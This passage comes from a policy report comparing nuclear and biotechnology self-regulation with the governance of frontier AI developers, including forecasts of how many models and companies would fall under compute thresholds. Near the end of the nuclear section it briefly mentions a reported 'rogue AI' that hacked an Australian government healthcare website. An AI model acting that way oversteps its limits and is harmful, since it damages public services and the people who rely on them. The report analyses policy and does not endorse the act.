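The fall in automatic shutdowns is the most relevant to safety, because each shutdown means something has gone wrong. Output reached 76% in 1995 and then dipped, mostly because ten reactors produced nothing in 1997.

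INPO doesn't deserve all the credit for the improvement. The NRC also imposed many new requirements after Three Mile Island, and it used performance figures to press weak utilities so hard that INPO complained. More than 40 new plants opened after 1980, and they may have been better from the start. In the 1990s, some states began to expose utilities to competition, which made every lost day of output more expensive. American reactors still produced less than 60% of their maximum output in 1987, when INPO was seven years old, which suggests that it was slow to have an effect. There was no comparable group of American plants outside INPO, so nobody can say how much of the improvement it caused.

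The two sets of inspectors also missed damage at Davis-Besse. In 2002 workers there found that acid had eaten a hole through the reactor's thick steel lid, leaving only a lining about a centimetre thick. The NRC had wanted the plant to shut for an inspection by the end of 2001, but let it run six weeks longer after the owner objected.

### Taking the system worldwide

After Chernobyl, operators worldwide drew the same lesson that American operators had drawn from Three Mile Island. In 1989 operators from both sides of the Cold War met in Moscow and founded the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO), which eventually included every company that runs a commercial reactor. The IBEW Journal (2001) reports that WANO adopted INPO's performance measures the year it was founded. WANO also sent teams of foreign engineers to review its members' plants.

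*A limit to improvement?* (Nuclear Engineering International, 2000) reports that the results of WANO's members improved for several years and then levelled off. This suggests that comparing plants may help even without INPO's other powers, although some of the improvement probably had other causes. But WANO had no common insurer and no world regulator behind it. Before 2011 it aimed to review each plant only about once every six years, and its reviewers concentrated on how staff ran a plant rather than on whether its design could survive a disaster.

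Governments made their own agreement, the Convention on Nuclear Safety, which took effect in 1996. Every three years, members report on the safety of their reactors and question one another at a meeting in Vienna. The convention provides for no inspectors or penalties, so a government that ignores other members' criticism risks little except embarrassment.

A government is easier to bind to a safety standard when it wants something from its neighbours. Lithuania closed its two RBMK reactors, in 2004 and 2009, because the European Union had made this a condition of membership. Russia faced no such condition and still runs several modified RBMKs.

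### Fukushima

The Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO) was a member of WANO, and Japan was a party to the convention. In 2008 TEPCO's engineers used a government earthquake assessment to estimate that a tsunami could reach 15.7 metres at the Fukushima Daiichi plant. The plant's defences were designed for a maximum of 5.7 metres, and most of its reactors stood on ground 10 metres above the sea.

That July a senior executive, Sakae Muto, decided to ask a society of civil engineers to study the method behind the estimate before TEPCO built anything. The company did not show the regulator the 15.7-metre figure until 7 March 2011. Four days later, an earthquake sent a tsunami of about that height over the site. The plant lost the power it needed for cooling, three reactors melted down, and more than 150,000 people left their homes.

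Muto considered the estimate too uncertain to act on at once, and in 2025 Japan's Supreme Court upheld his acquittal on criminal charges. Another utility on the same coast had been more cautious. Its Onagawa plant was closer to the earthquake and was hit by a wave of about 13 metres, but the company had built it on higher ground, and all three reactors shut down safely. If every Japanese utility had been required to match the most careful one, Fukushima Daiichi would probably have been much better protected.

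Japan's regulator was part of the ministry that promoted nuclear power. In 2000 an engineer who had inspected TEPCO's reactors for General Electric told officials that the company had falsified safety records. The officials gave his name to TEPCO, and the public did not learn of the scandal for another two years. By contrast, a report from General Electric's engineers had led the NRC to close the plant at Peach Bottom.

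After the disaster, Japan shut all its reactors, and Germany decided to abandon nuclear power. Japanese utilities had always been at risk from one another's accidents, but this had not led them to police TEPCO. Switzerland then proposed amending the convention to require governments to upgrade older reactors. The United States and Russia opposed the amendment, and in 2015 members instead adopted a declaration that is not legally binding.

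### Which conditions AI developers share

Japanese utilities had much the same reasons to police one another as American ones, but a weaker regulator. They also lacked an equally strong version of INPO until after the Fukushima disaster, and no American plant has faced a tsunami that large, so the comparison can't show exactly how much the regulator mattered. Still, together with Peach Bottom, it suggests that a shared reputation is not enough.

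| Condition | US utilities after 1979 | Japanese utilities before 2011 | Leading AI developers in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One company's accident would hurt the others | Yes | Yes | Probably |
| Sites are few, fixed and easy to compare | Yes | Yes | Only partly |
| Companies gain little by getting ahead of each other | Yes | Mostly | No |
| A regulator will close a dangerous operation | Yes | Rarely | Sometimes, without settled rules |

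Many people in AI recognise the first condition. Bhardwaj argues in *AI giants are one big mistake away from catastrophe* (2026) that the largest companies increasingly see themselves as hostages of one another, and Trout expects an AI version of Three Mile Island to damage the whole industry. But a company might gain customers when a competitor is disgraced. Not every company wants to be policed, either. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg reportedly advised President Trump against an industry standards body (Gold, *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body*, 2026).

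Reactors stay in one place for decades, and most American ones follow a few well-known designs. The oil spill commission doubted that oil companies could copy INPO exactly, because their technology varied more and they had more secrets to protect from competitors than nuclear operators did. Both differences are probably greater in AI, where companies replace their best models within months and their training methods are among their most valuable secrets.

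The largest difference is that AI developers compete with one another, while American utilities in 1979 were mostly regional monopolies. State officials usually let utilities pass safety costs on to customers, so complying with a safety rule cost them little. A utility in Illinois lost no customers to one in Pennsylvania when it stopped a reactor for repairs, and it had little reason to hide its methods. An AI developer that stops may lose business to its rivals, so making it comply would take a much larger penalty.

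Yet the companies' current plan has weaker enforcement than the utilities had. In September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body (The Straits Times, *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*, 2026). *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that they hope to launch it by early 2027. The body would set standards for testing models and reporting incidents, and would certify outside auditors. The companies first wanted federal oversight, but a draft executive order failed to win enough support within the administration, so they plan to go ahead without it. Nobody has said how the body would enforce its rules.

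The proposed AI body is modeled on FINRA, which regulates American stockbrokers. But brokers who deal with the public are legally required to belong to FINRA, which can expel them from the business, and a federal agency supervises it. Without these features, the AI body would resemble INPO without the NRC. INPO alone failed for two years to get Peach Bottom to change.

Trout suggests using insurance to provide some of the missing enforcement. Governments would require the main AI developers to insure against catastrophes, ideally through a company they owned together. That insurer could inspect them, fund safety research and charge careless developers more. Trout works for a company that insures AI and so has an interest in the idea, but the nuclear insurer is a real precedent. However, insurance would bind a developer only if the law stopped it from operating without cover, and no insurer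 could compensate for a disaster that destroyed its customers too.

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reviews studies that compare AI with nuclear technology and finds that researchers are quite optimistic about borrowing from domestic nuclear safety rules. The American record partly supports that optimism, but only for companies within reach of a strong regulator. A developer abroad would be more like TEPCO, which belonged to the World Association of Nuclear Operators but decided for itself how to respond to the tsunami risk.

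American utilities also shared a reputation before the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, but did little to protect it until the accident frightened them. They were fortunate that it probably killed nobody. AI developers may already be getting warnings that fall short of disaster, such as the rogue AI that Bhardwaj says hacked a government healthcare website in Australia. Soviet reactor designers got such a warning at Leningrad in 1975, but Chernobyl's operators were still running the same kind of reactor 11 years later.

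## Did biotechnology's safety rules hold as the tools spread?

Few organisations can afford a nuclear reactor, so the number that must follow reactor safety rules grows slowly. Genetic engineering spread much faster. In 1973 only a few laboratories could join genes from different species, but about ten years later universities and companies in many countries were doing it routinely. Most of the scientists behind the first safety rules knew one another. If restraint weakens as more people can use a technology, those rules should have collapsed once thousands of strangers could do the same experiments.

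### The pause on recombinant DNA

Recombinant DNA is DNA made by joining pieces from different sources. In the early 1970s the biochemist Paul Berg planned to put DNA from a monkey virus into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. The virus could cause tumours in hamsters, and colleagues worried that the altered bacteria might escape and spread cancer, so Berg postponed the experiment.

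In July 1974 he and ten other scientists published a letter asking researchers everywhere to hold off on experiments that gave bacteria new toxins or resistance to antibiotics, and on experiments that used DNA from animal viruses. They could not punish anyone who ignored them, and many scientists objected. Even so, nobody seems to have broken the pause, which the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* calls "universally observed".

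Scientists gave up little by complying with the pause. It lasted only seven months, didn't affect most of biology, and didn't put them behind their rivals, who were waiting too. Violations would also have been hard to hide, because academic scientists get credit for a discovery only by publishing it.

In February 1975 about 150 scientists met at Asilomar, a conference centre in California, to decide what should replace the pause. They agreed that most experiments could resume if the precautions matched the danger. Riskier work would need sealed laboratories and weakened bacteria that couldn't survive outside them. Lawyers there warned that anyone harmed by an escaped organism could sue, which reportedly alarmed many of the scientists.

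The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, turned these ideas into detailed guidelines in June 1976. It also prohibited some experiments, including the deliberate release of altered organisms into the environment. Scientists who broke the guidelines could lose their NIH grants. But the guidelines did not bind companies, or even researchers funded by other federal agencies. Within weeks, Senators Jacob Javits and Edward Kennedy urged President Ford to make sure everyone followed them. Congress considered several bills over the next two years but passed none.

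Most companies seem to have followed the guidelines anyway, and from 1980 they could register their projects with NIH voluntarily. They had reasons to cooperate. A scandal might have persuaded Congress to pass a stricter law, and a company that ignored the accepted precautions would have had a weak defense if it was sued over an accident. A few places had already made the guidelines law. In 1977 Cambridge, Massachusetts, the home of Harvard and MIT, applied them to all recombinant DNA research in the city, whoever funded it.

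### Breaking the guidelines

Cook-Deegan's *Do Research Moratoria Work?* examines three cases in which researchers departed from the rules. In one, a team at the University of California, San Francisco, was racing a Harvard group in 1977 to copy the gene for insulin. The team used a carrier molecule that NIH had not yet approved, then said it had destroyed the results and repeated the work with an approved one. In another, Harvard researchers did experiments before the university had a required agreement with NIH.

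The most serious case involved Martin Cline, a blood specialist at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA). In the summer of 1980 he put recombinant genes into the bone marrow of two patients with a severe inherited anaemia, one in Israel and one in Italy. He had permission from neither UCLA nor NIH, and he had told the Israeli hospital that he would not use recombinant DNA. The treatment apparently neither helped nor harmed the patients.

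Cline had to resign as head of his division, though he remained a professor. According to DAB (1982), a ruling by the US health department's appeals board, NIH withheld $162,283 from one of his grants. Although he did the experiment abroad, the American rules still applied because he depended on American funding. No other researcher is known to have tried gene therapy without permission in the following years. NIH scientists began the first officially approved treatment in 1990.

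Following the guidelines could be burdensome. Work with the human insulin gene required the strictest precautions, so in 1978 the Harvard group flew to a British military laboratory at Porton Down to do it, but the experiment failed. Scientists working with the company Genentech won the race using a gene that chemists had built from scratch, which was subject to looser rules. If NIH had kept such strict requirements for decades, more teams would probably have looked for ways around them.

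NIH relaxed its recombinant DNA guidelines slightly in 1978 and 1980, then very quickly in the early 1980s. Tests had shown that the weakened bacteria survived poorly outside the laboratory, and that a virus's DNA was much less infectious inside bacteria than the virus itself. Nobody had traced an illness to a recombinant organism. Other countries relaxed their rules at about the same time. The precautions probably delayed the research by no more than two or three years.

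*Self-Regulation of Science* (Baskin, Gatter and colleagues, 2016) cites the first NIH guidelines as evidence that scientists can regulate themselves. The 1974 pause is good evidence for this, but the guidelines are weaker evidence because NIH could take away a scientist's funding. Neither tested for long whether strict rules survive as a technology spreads, because NIH relaxed the rules just as many newcomers were arriving. Both held mainly because complying was easy at first and the danger turned out to be small before complying became hard.

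### Viruses made more dangerous on purpose

Gain-of-function research, which gives a virus or other organism new or stronger abilities, is still dangerous. In 2011 two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. H5N1 had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it, but it rarely spread between people. The scientists wanted to know whether it could start a pandemic, but critics feared that a laboratory accident would start one.

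NIH had paid for both experiments. A government advisory board asked the teams to leave out important details, then changed its mind after they revised their papers, and both papers appeared in 2012. That January, 39 flu researchers announced a voluntary 60-day pause on such work. The pause lasted a year, and researchers seem to have observed it. As in 1974, few laboratories could do the experiments, and most of their leaders knew one another.

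In 2014 US government laboratories had a series of accidents. Workers may have been exposed to live anthrax, and someone found forgotten vials of smallpox in an NIH storeroom. That October the government stopped funding research that might make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous, and asked scientists with other funding to stop too. It lifted the pause in December 2017 and set up a panel to review the riskiest proposals, but the panel reviewed only a handful over the next few years.

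American funding rules could not bind researchers who had other sources of money. In 2013 a Chinese team supported by Chinese public money published experiments with hybrid flu viruses. In 2022 scientists at Boston University combined the original Covid virus with part of the Omicron variant. The university said it had not needed NIH's approval because it had paid for the experiments itself.

American officials also had little influence over the Wuhan Institute of Virology, which received some NIH money through an American charity. After the pandemic began, they asked for the institute's laboratory records and did not get them. In 2023 the US government barred the institute from American funding for ten years. Scientists still disagree about whether the pandemic began with a laboratory accident. American money was only a small part of the institute's budget, so losing it gave the institute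 little reason to help settle the question.

### The policy of July 2026

The Biden administration wrote stricter rules that were due to take effect on 6 May 2025. The day before, President Trump signed an executive order that stopped federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research and called for a replacement policy within 120 days. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) lists the agency's notices from that May and June on carrying out the order. The government had suspended 40 projects by the end of the year, about half of them on tuberculosis, according to the Chinese news site Huxiu (2026).

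The replacement came on 20 July 2026, more than ten months late. In it, the United States Government (2026) prohibits federal funding for research that could seriously harm society by producing any of seven results, such as making a germ spread more easily, helping it resist treatment or recreating an extinct one. The main steps are:

1. Before applying for money, scientists must state in writing whether their work could produce any of these results.
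2. If it could, their university helps them assess the risks and plan changes to the experiment.
3. An independent board then advises the funding agency on whether the work is safe to fund. Each year it may also audit up to a quarter of the cases in which scientists said that the rule did not apply.
4. Scientists who unexpectedly create something prohibited must stop at once and report it within 24 hours.

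A scientist or a whole institution that breaks the rules can lose federal life sciences funding for up to five years. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a large university receives $100 million a year. Losing five years of funding would cost it $500 million, so even a 1% chance of being caught gives an expected loss of $5 million, probably far more than it could gain from one forbidden experiment. A private laboratory with no federal money would lose nothing from this penalty, even if officials were certain to find out.

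The policy narrows this gap a little. Universities that receive federal money must report risky work funded by other sources. Institutions with no federal money are only "strongly encouraged" to take similar precautions, although ignoring this advice could make it harder to get grants later. The government acknowledges in a footnote that stopping all such research would require a new law.

Some scientists think the policy is also too broad. The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, who has long wanted tighter controls, said it could prove either too lax or too strict, according to Huxiu. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity specialist at Johns Hopkins University, thought it would discourage all research on infectious diseases. CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* reports that Allen Segal of the American Society for Microbiology would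 rather spend money on safer laboratories and training. If the critics are right, the policy burdens careful scientists while not restricting privately funded ones.

A government can also regulate laboratories it does not fund. *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids* explains that American law requires anyone who keeps smallpox or another listed germ to register with the government, whoever is paying. Canada licenses laboratories, including private ones, that handle dangerous germs. But a list of known germs works less well for an experiment that turns a mild germ into a dangerous one.

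The number of laboratories able to do such work has grown quickly. In 2023 researchers at King's College London and George Mason University counted 51 operating laboratories with the highest level of containment, about twice as many as a decade earlier, and 18 more under construction or planned. Laboratories one containment level lower, where scientists do much of the research on dangerous flu viruses, are far more common.

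This growth makes accidents more likely, but it doesn't explain why the American rules have missed so much. Laboratories that depend on NIH funding have to follow NIH's rules no matter how many there are, but a laboratory funded entirely by a private donor doesn't. The number of independent funders therefore matters more than the number of laboratories. A law covering every laboratory in the country would make the number of funders much less important, but it wouldn't apply abroad, where most of the new laboratories are.

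### Screening orders for synthetic DNA

Scientists no longer need a sample of a virus to get its genes, because companies make DNA to order. In 2006 journalists at *The Guardian* bought a short fragment of smallpox DNA from a supplier that had not properly checked who they were. The fragment was harmless, but the purchase showed that someone with worse intentions might also have been able to buy one.

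Companies that sell synthetic DNA can compare each order with the genes of dangerous germs and, if they find a match, check that the customer has a good reason to want it. In 2009 five companies founded the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, whose members promise to do both. *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids* reports that the consortium now has 36 members, which together have about 80% of the world market. Members were due to begin screening pieces as short as 50 letters of genetic code in 2026, down from 200.

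Companies acted early partly because they wanted any later government rules to be sensible, according to *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies*. Large suppliers also have a reputation to protect, as did the electricity companies that inspected one another's reactors. The membership includes the large Chinese suppliers BGI, GenScript and Tsingke, although China has no national screening policy.

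The other 20% of the market is harder to assess. Some suppliers outside the consortium follow its standard, but nobody requires them to. Tests have also found that some members do not screen orders consistently.

Cost is one reason. *Evaluating AI-assisted customer verification for synthetic nucleic acid screening* cites an estimate of £0.95 per order for checking that customers who want longer pieces of DNA are legitimate. That is small compared with the cost of a pandemic, but the company pays it on every order and most of the benefit goes to other people. Customers may also prefer a supplier that asks fewer questions and delivers sooner.

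Companies that screen carefully want a law because it would force their cheaper rivals to screen too. In June 2026 American DNA manufacturers joined scientists and former officials in calling for mandatory screening, in GEN's *Open Letter* (2026). The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI also signed, according to the letter's co-organiser in FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). Large companies may also have self-interested motives. Mehta and Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, warn that large companies can afford to comply more easily than small ones, so a badly designed law could protect them from competition.

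### From promises to purchasing rules

The US government has so far relied on its research funding to get DNA suppliers to screen orders. Under a framework issued in 2024, federally funded researchers could buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that did so. The May 2025 executive order called for a revised version within 90 days. The White House published it 15 months late, on 5 November 2026, and it will take full effect in October 2027.

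The new version is much stricter, according to *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, an analysis by the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a security charity. Previously, suppliers could declare that they complied. Now they will need certification, and a government agency will test them and their screening software. They must also report suspicious orders and keep records for at least eight years. If a researcher buys from an uncertified supplier, the whole university could lose its federal funding for up to five years.

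The policy still covers only buyers with federal funding. About three-quarters of American customers for synthetic DNA have it, and Mehta and Hopkins estimate that the United States accounts for 30–40% of the world's purchases. If federally funded customers buy about as much as others do, the policy directly covers 23–30% of the world market.

Its influence should be wider than that, since a supplier may find it easier to screen every order than to sort its customers by who funds them. Mehta and Hopkins think a law covering all American buyers could make about half of global orders less risky, because foreign suppliers would have to comply to sell there. A supplier that sells only to private customers outside the United States would still have little reason to screen.

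Other governments have made similar plans, but *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids* found that no country had made screening compulsory by early 2026:

| Place | Measure | Position in late 2026 | Who would have to comply |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | White House policy | Takes full effect in October 2027 | Buyers with federal life sciences funding, and their suppliers |
| United States | Bills in the Senate and the House | Before Congress | Private suppliers too |
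| European Union | Biotech Act | Proposed; adoption expected in 2027 | Every company that sells synthetic DNA in the EU |
| New Zealand | Gene Technology Bill | Stalled over its rules on genetically modified organisms | Every supplier |
| United Kingdom | Guidance from 2024 | Published | Nobody, because it is voluntary |

The European proposal has the clearest penalty, a fine of up to 5% of a company's worldwide annual revenue. European ministers first debated it in June, according to Agence Europe's *EU Council adopts position on European biotech directive*. The US House bill was introduced on 31 August and went to committee, according to Policy Soup's *H.R. 10197 (119th)* (2026). NTI wants Congress to combine it with the Senate bill early in the new session.

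Benchtop synthesisers, which let a laboratory make its own DNA, may soon make these rules less effective. *Strengthening global biosecurity for synthetic nucleic acid technology* warns that screening by commercial suppliers will no longer be enough. If thousands of laboratories owned one of these machines, a rule that relied on each of them to check its own work would be very hard to enforce. The new American policy instead requires the machine to refuse any job that approved software has not authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use. Enforcement then depends mainly on the few companies that make the machines, at least until someone sells one without the safeguard or a user learns to disable it.

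The voluntary standard has survived the growth in suppliers. The consortium has grown from five members to 36, including companies whose governments do not require screening. The cost of screening and the lack of any legal penalty for skipping it explain uneven compliance better than the number of suppliers does. But the spread of the technology makes the remaining gap more dangerous, because someone looking for a careless supplier needs to find only one.

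Sentinel Bio, a charity that funds work in this field, accepts that some gap in screening will remain. In *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026) explain that its goal for 2030 is for more than 80% of suppliers to screen both orders and customers. They also want governments and companies to avoid revealing which suppliers might let a dangerous order through. Incomplete screening can still deter attackers, because those who can't tell which suppliers are careless risk being reported with every attempt.

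### He Jiankui's edited babies

In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited when they were embryos. He had tried to make them resistant to HIV, which their father carried. A third child with edited genes was born the following year. Such changes can be passed on to later generations, and many scientists thought the method far too unreliable. At an international meeting in 2015, leading researchers had called it irresponsible to start pregnancies with edited embryos before the safety problems were solved and society broadly agreed.

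Chinese guidelines from 2003 prohibited starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo, but they set no clear criminal penalty. He Jiankui's team used forged ethics papers to recruit couples. Several American scientists knew about his plans, and at least one learned of the pregnancy months before the announcement, but none spoke out publicly. The risk of detection would not have deterred him, because he intended to announce the result himself and seems to have expected praise.

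In December 2019 a Chinese court sentenced He Jiankui to three years in prison for practising medicine illegally and fined him three million yuan, about $430,000. Two colleagues received lighter sentences. In March 2021 China made implanting an edited embryo a specific crime, with a maximum sentence of seven years. He Jiankui left prison in 2022 and returned to research.

The spread of CRISPR, the gene-editing method He Jiankui used, clearly mattered. It was only six years old, yet so cheap and simple that a scientist with little experience in the field could try it. But thousands of laboratories had CRISPR by then, and his is the only one known to have produced gene-edited children. If 1,000 teams could have done this and one did, 99.9% of them followed the rule, but it still failed to bind everyone.

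That single failure did limited damage, since it affected three children and perhaps their descendants. When each violation harms so few people, a rule that almost everyone obeys prevents almost as much harm as a universal one. It also helped that other scientists had little to gain from editing embryos, because couples can usually avoid passing on a serious genetic disease by testing several embryos and choosing a healthy one. In 2019 the Russian biologist Denis Rebrikov said he wanted to edit embryos to prevent inherited deafness, but Russia's health ministry called this premature, and he did not announce a pregnancy.

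Commercial interest in editing embryos is growing. In 2025 the American companies Manhattan Genomics, Bootstrap Bio and Preventive said they were working towards it, and Preventive had raised about $30 million. The companies said they would establish that the method was safe before it was used to have children. In May 2025, three professional and industry groups for gene and cell therapy called for a ten-year worldwide moratorium.

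Since 2015 Congress has barred American regulators from considering applications to start a pregnancy with an edited embryo, a restriction it must renew every year. Founders of embryo-editing companies have reportedly considered working in Honduras or the United Arab Emirates. The rule held for years while almost nobody could make money by breaking it. If companies come to expect large profits, obeying the rule will mean giving up more money, and a national ban will do little to stop a company that can move its clinic abroad.

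### Mirror life

Scientists have also called for restraint before anyone can break the rule. Many molecules in living things can take either of two mirror-image forms, like a left and a right hand. Living cells build proteins from left-handed components and DNA from right-handed ones. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms throughout. Nobody has made one, and in 2024 experts thought it would take at least another ten years.

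Some scientists working towards mirror cells began to worry about what would happen if one escaped. Immune systems recognise germs partly by the shape of their molecules, so people, animals and plants might have little defence against a mirror bacterium. The viruses and microbes that keep ordinary bacteria in check might not be able to attack it either. In December 2024, 38 scientists, including several who had hoped to make mirror cells, warned that such an organism could cause a global disaster. They asked researchers not to create one, and funders not to pay for it, unless new evidence showed it would be safe. They did not object to making single mirror molecules, which could serve as long-lasting drugs.

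The United States made part of this request a rule in its July 2026 policy on dangerous research, which prohibited federal funding for creating mirror organisms. Huxiu reported in September that no government had banned the work by law and that scientists disagreed about whether to prohibit it.

Complying requires very little sacrifice today, as it did in 1974. Nobody is close to making a profitable mirror bacterium, and the people closest to being able to make one are among those who object to it. But the risk from mirror life depends much more on the least careful laboratory than the risk from editing babies does. If the scientists are right about the danger, one escaped organism could be enough to cause the harm they fear, so compliance by 999 out of 1,000 laboratories would not help much.

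The tools for building cells from scratch will probably become cheaper and more widely available, and a voluntary agreement among a few dozen specialists will then have to restrain people who never joined it. Governments have time to pass a law before that happens, while it would still put nobody out of business, but they have rarely acted that early in biotechnology. China made implanting edited embryos a specific crime only after He Jiankui had done it, and Congress is still considering a screening law 20 years after journalists bought a piece of smallpox DNA.

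## How many AI developers there are and whether a breach could be detected

Biotechnology's safety rules depended more on the number of independent funders than on the number of laboratories. It also matters what one counts in AI, because the number of powerful models is growing quickly while the number of organisations that can train the best ones is not clearly growing.

### Counting models

The European Union's AI Act has a compute threshold of 10²⁵ operations, and the Biden administration's export rules of January 2025 had one of 10²⁶. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast how many models would exceed each threshold:

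1. They projected the world's computing power for AI, which they expected to grow about fourfold a year.
2. They assumed that developers would use 40% of it to train models for release in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028. The rest would go to running models and doing experiments.
3. They divided the training share among large and small models in the same way as developers had from 2017 to 2023. In 2023, models within a factor of ten of the largest used about 90% of it.

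They ran the calculation 1,000 times with slightly different assumptions. The table gives the median results, with 90% ranges in brackets:

| Year | Total above 10²⁵ by year's end | Total above 10²⁶ by year's end | New models that year within a factor of ten of the largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 45 (32–64) | 7 (3–11) | 14 (7–25) |
| 2026 | 77 (51–119) | 24 (12–38) | 15 (6–29) |
| 2027 | 117 (76–201) | 47 (27–81) | 16 (7–31) |
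| 2028 | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) | 15 (7–35) |

The totals rise because the thresholds stay fixed while training runs get bigger. The last column barely changes because its threshold rises with the largest model.

There were 24 models above 10²⁵ at the end of 2024 and 30 by mid-April 2025. At that rate there would have been about 45 by the end of 2025, the same as the median forecast. The figures for 2026 are much harder to check, because developers now publish little about how they train their best models. *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025), from the research group Epoch AI, forecasts about 30 models above 10²⁶ by the start of 2027, with a plausible range of 10 to 80. That is close to Kumar and Manning's 24, but both forecasts rely on Epoch AI's database.

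Both forecasts also leave out many models. Epoch AI counts a model and its later versions as one, so DeepSeek's V3 and the R1 model built from it count once. The database covers only notable models, such as those that set records or have many users. In May 2025 Epoch AI knew of at least 324 models likely trained with more than 10²³ operations, but considered only 156 of them notable. The database probably leaves out far fewer models near the frontier.

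Kumar and Manning warn that growth in the number of frontier AI models could strain regulators. Their median forecasts imply about 22 new models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP in 2025 and 48 in 2028. Regulators can handle that many if governments pay for enough staff, since chemical weapons inspectors already visit about 200 sites a year.

Regulators could instead raise the threshold as the largest models grow, which would leave about 15 new models a year above it. But if the computation needed for a given capability keeps falling threefold a year, a developer in 2028 could match a 2025 model that took 10²⁶ operations with only about 4 × 10²⁴. A rising threshold would then exempt more and more models as capable as those that once concerned regulators.

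### Counting developers

One company can release several models a year, so there are fewer frontier developers than frontier models. In October, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 shared first place on Epoch AI's index of general ability, with Google's Gemini 4 Argon not far behind. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 then set a new record in November, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*.

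Five developers stand out by computing power. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026) lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta's AI laboratory and SpaceXAI. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that at the end of 2025 OpenAI had the equivalent of 1.7 million H100 chips, or 10–15% of the AI computing power in operation worldwide. Anthropic probably had more than a million, and SpaceXAI 600,000 to 700,000. Google and Meta own more chips than that, but use many of them for cloud customers or for choosing what people see on Instagram. The five together probably used less than half of the world's total.

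Kumar and Manning expected more developers to join the leaders, naming xAI, Inflection and Mistral as newcomers. But Microsoft had already hired most of Inflection's staff in 2024, and xAI, now SpaceXAI, has since agreed to rent one of its two largest data centres to Anthropic. OpenAI and Anthropic have been adding computing power faster than the rest of the world. If they started with 20% of the total and their share grew by a third each year, they would have 40% after two and a half years and about 80% after five. Epoch AI offers this as an illustration, since the two companies may not be able to afford such growth for that long.

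There are many more potential developers below the frontier. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* covers China's six leading AI firms, which together earn only about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic do. Others could join them. About 12,000 H100s running at half their maximum speed could perform 10²⁶ operations in 100 days. They would have cost a little under $400 million in 2025 and were less than 0.1% of the AI chips running at the end of that year. Hundreds of companies and dozens of governments could afford this, though most would struggle to hire people who could use the chips well.

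A standard covering only the most capable models may therefore need to bind just three to five companies for now, but one covering every model above a fixed capability level will have to bind more organisations every year.

### How followers catch up

Staying at the frontier is getting more expensive. Epoch AI found in 2025 that investment in the largest training run had been growing about threefold a year. But matching any past model is getting cheaper. If each year better algorithms cut the necessary computation threefold and chips become 30% more cost-effective, the cost of training a model with a given capability falls almost fourfold a year. A model that cost $400 million to train could be matched for about $100 million a year later, $26 million after two years and $7 million after three.

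Making a model cheaper to use gives more people access to a dangerous ability, but it does not mean that more organisations can build a model that has it. In a test that Bogaart and colleagues describe, the open-weight model GLM-5.3 hacked six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each by studying security fixes that had not yet reached users. The $1,000 covered running the model, and the Chinese company Z.ai had already spent much more to train it.

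When a model's weights are open, anyone can run it, and a developer that is behind can train it further instead of starting from scratch. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) found in December that the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind the best proprietary models in general ability, and Amazon's Ergo was 177 days behind.

The gap appears to be longer for hacking. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry, Epoch AI, October 2026) found that GLM-5.3 scored about as well as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) had put the gap at four to seven months for the previous version, GLM-5.2, shorter than the six to ten months for earlier open-weight models. Its American counterpart, CAISI, judged GLM-5.2 "significantly less capable than the strongest closed U.S. models". The AISI and Epoch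 AI estimates come from different tests, so they don't show whether the gap changed between the two versions.

These estimates suggest that Amodei's plan allows little time for extra safety work. If the leaders are six and a half months ahead and want to keep a three-month margin, they can spend only three and a half months on it. The real lead may be somewhat longer, because the estimates compare released models and companies usually have better ones in development. It could also be shorter, since a follower may keep its best model private.

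Followers can also learn from a rival's model through distillation, in which a developer sends the model many questions and trains its own model on the answers. OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had evidence of DeepSeek doing this with OpenAI's models, though DeepSeek has said it did not do so intentionally. A company can close suspicious accounts, but it can't stop distillation completely while it sells answers to the public.

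Secrecy might not preserve a lead for long either. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* describes the philosopher Toby Ord's research into Soviet spying on the Manhattan Project. Ord concluded that even if security were as tight as it was at Los Alamos, where scientists designed the first atomic bombs, key AI ideas would leak and rivals would stay close behind. He therefore opposes leaving safety work until just before someone builds very powerful AI.

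### Chips, uranium and germs

Governments can slow followers down by restricting something they need. Advanced chips are a better chokepoint than germs, but in most ways a worse one than enriched uranium:

| | Enriched uranium | Advanced AI chips | Dangerous germs |
|---|---|---|---|
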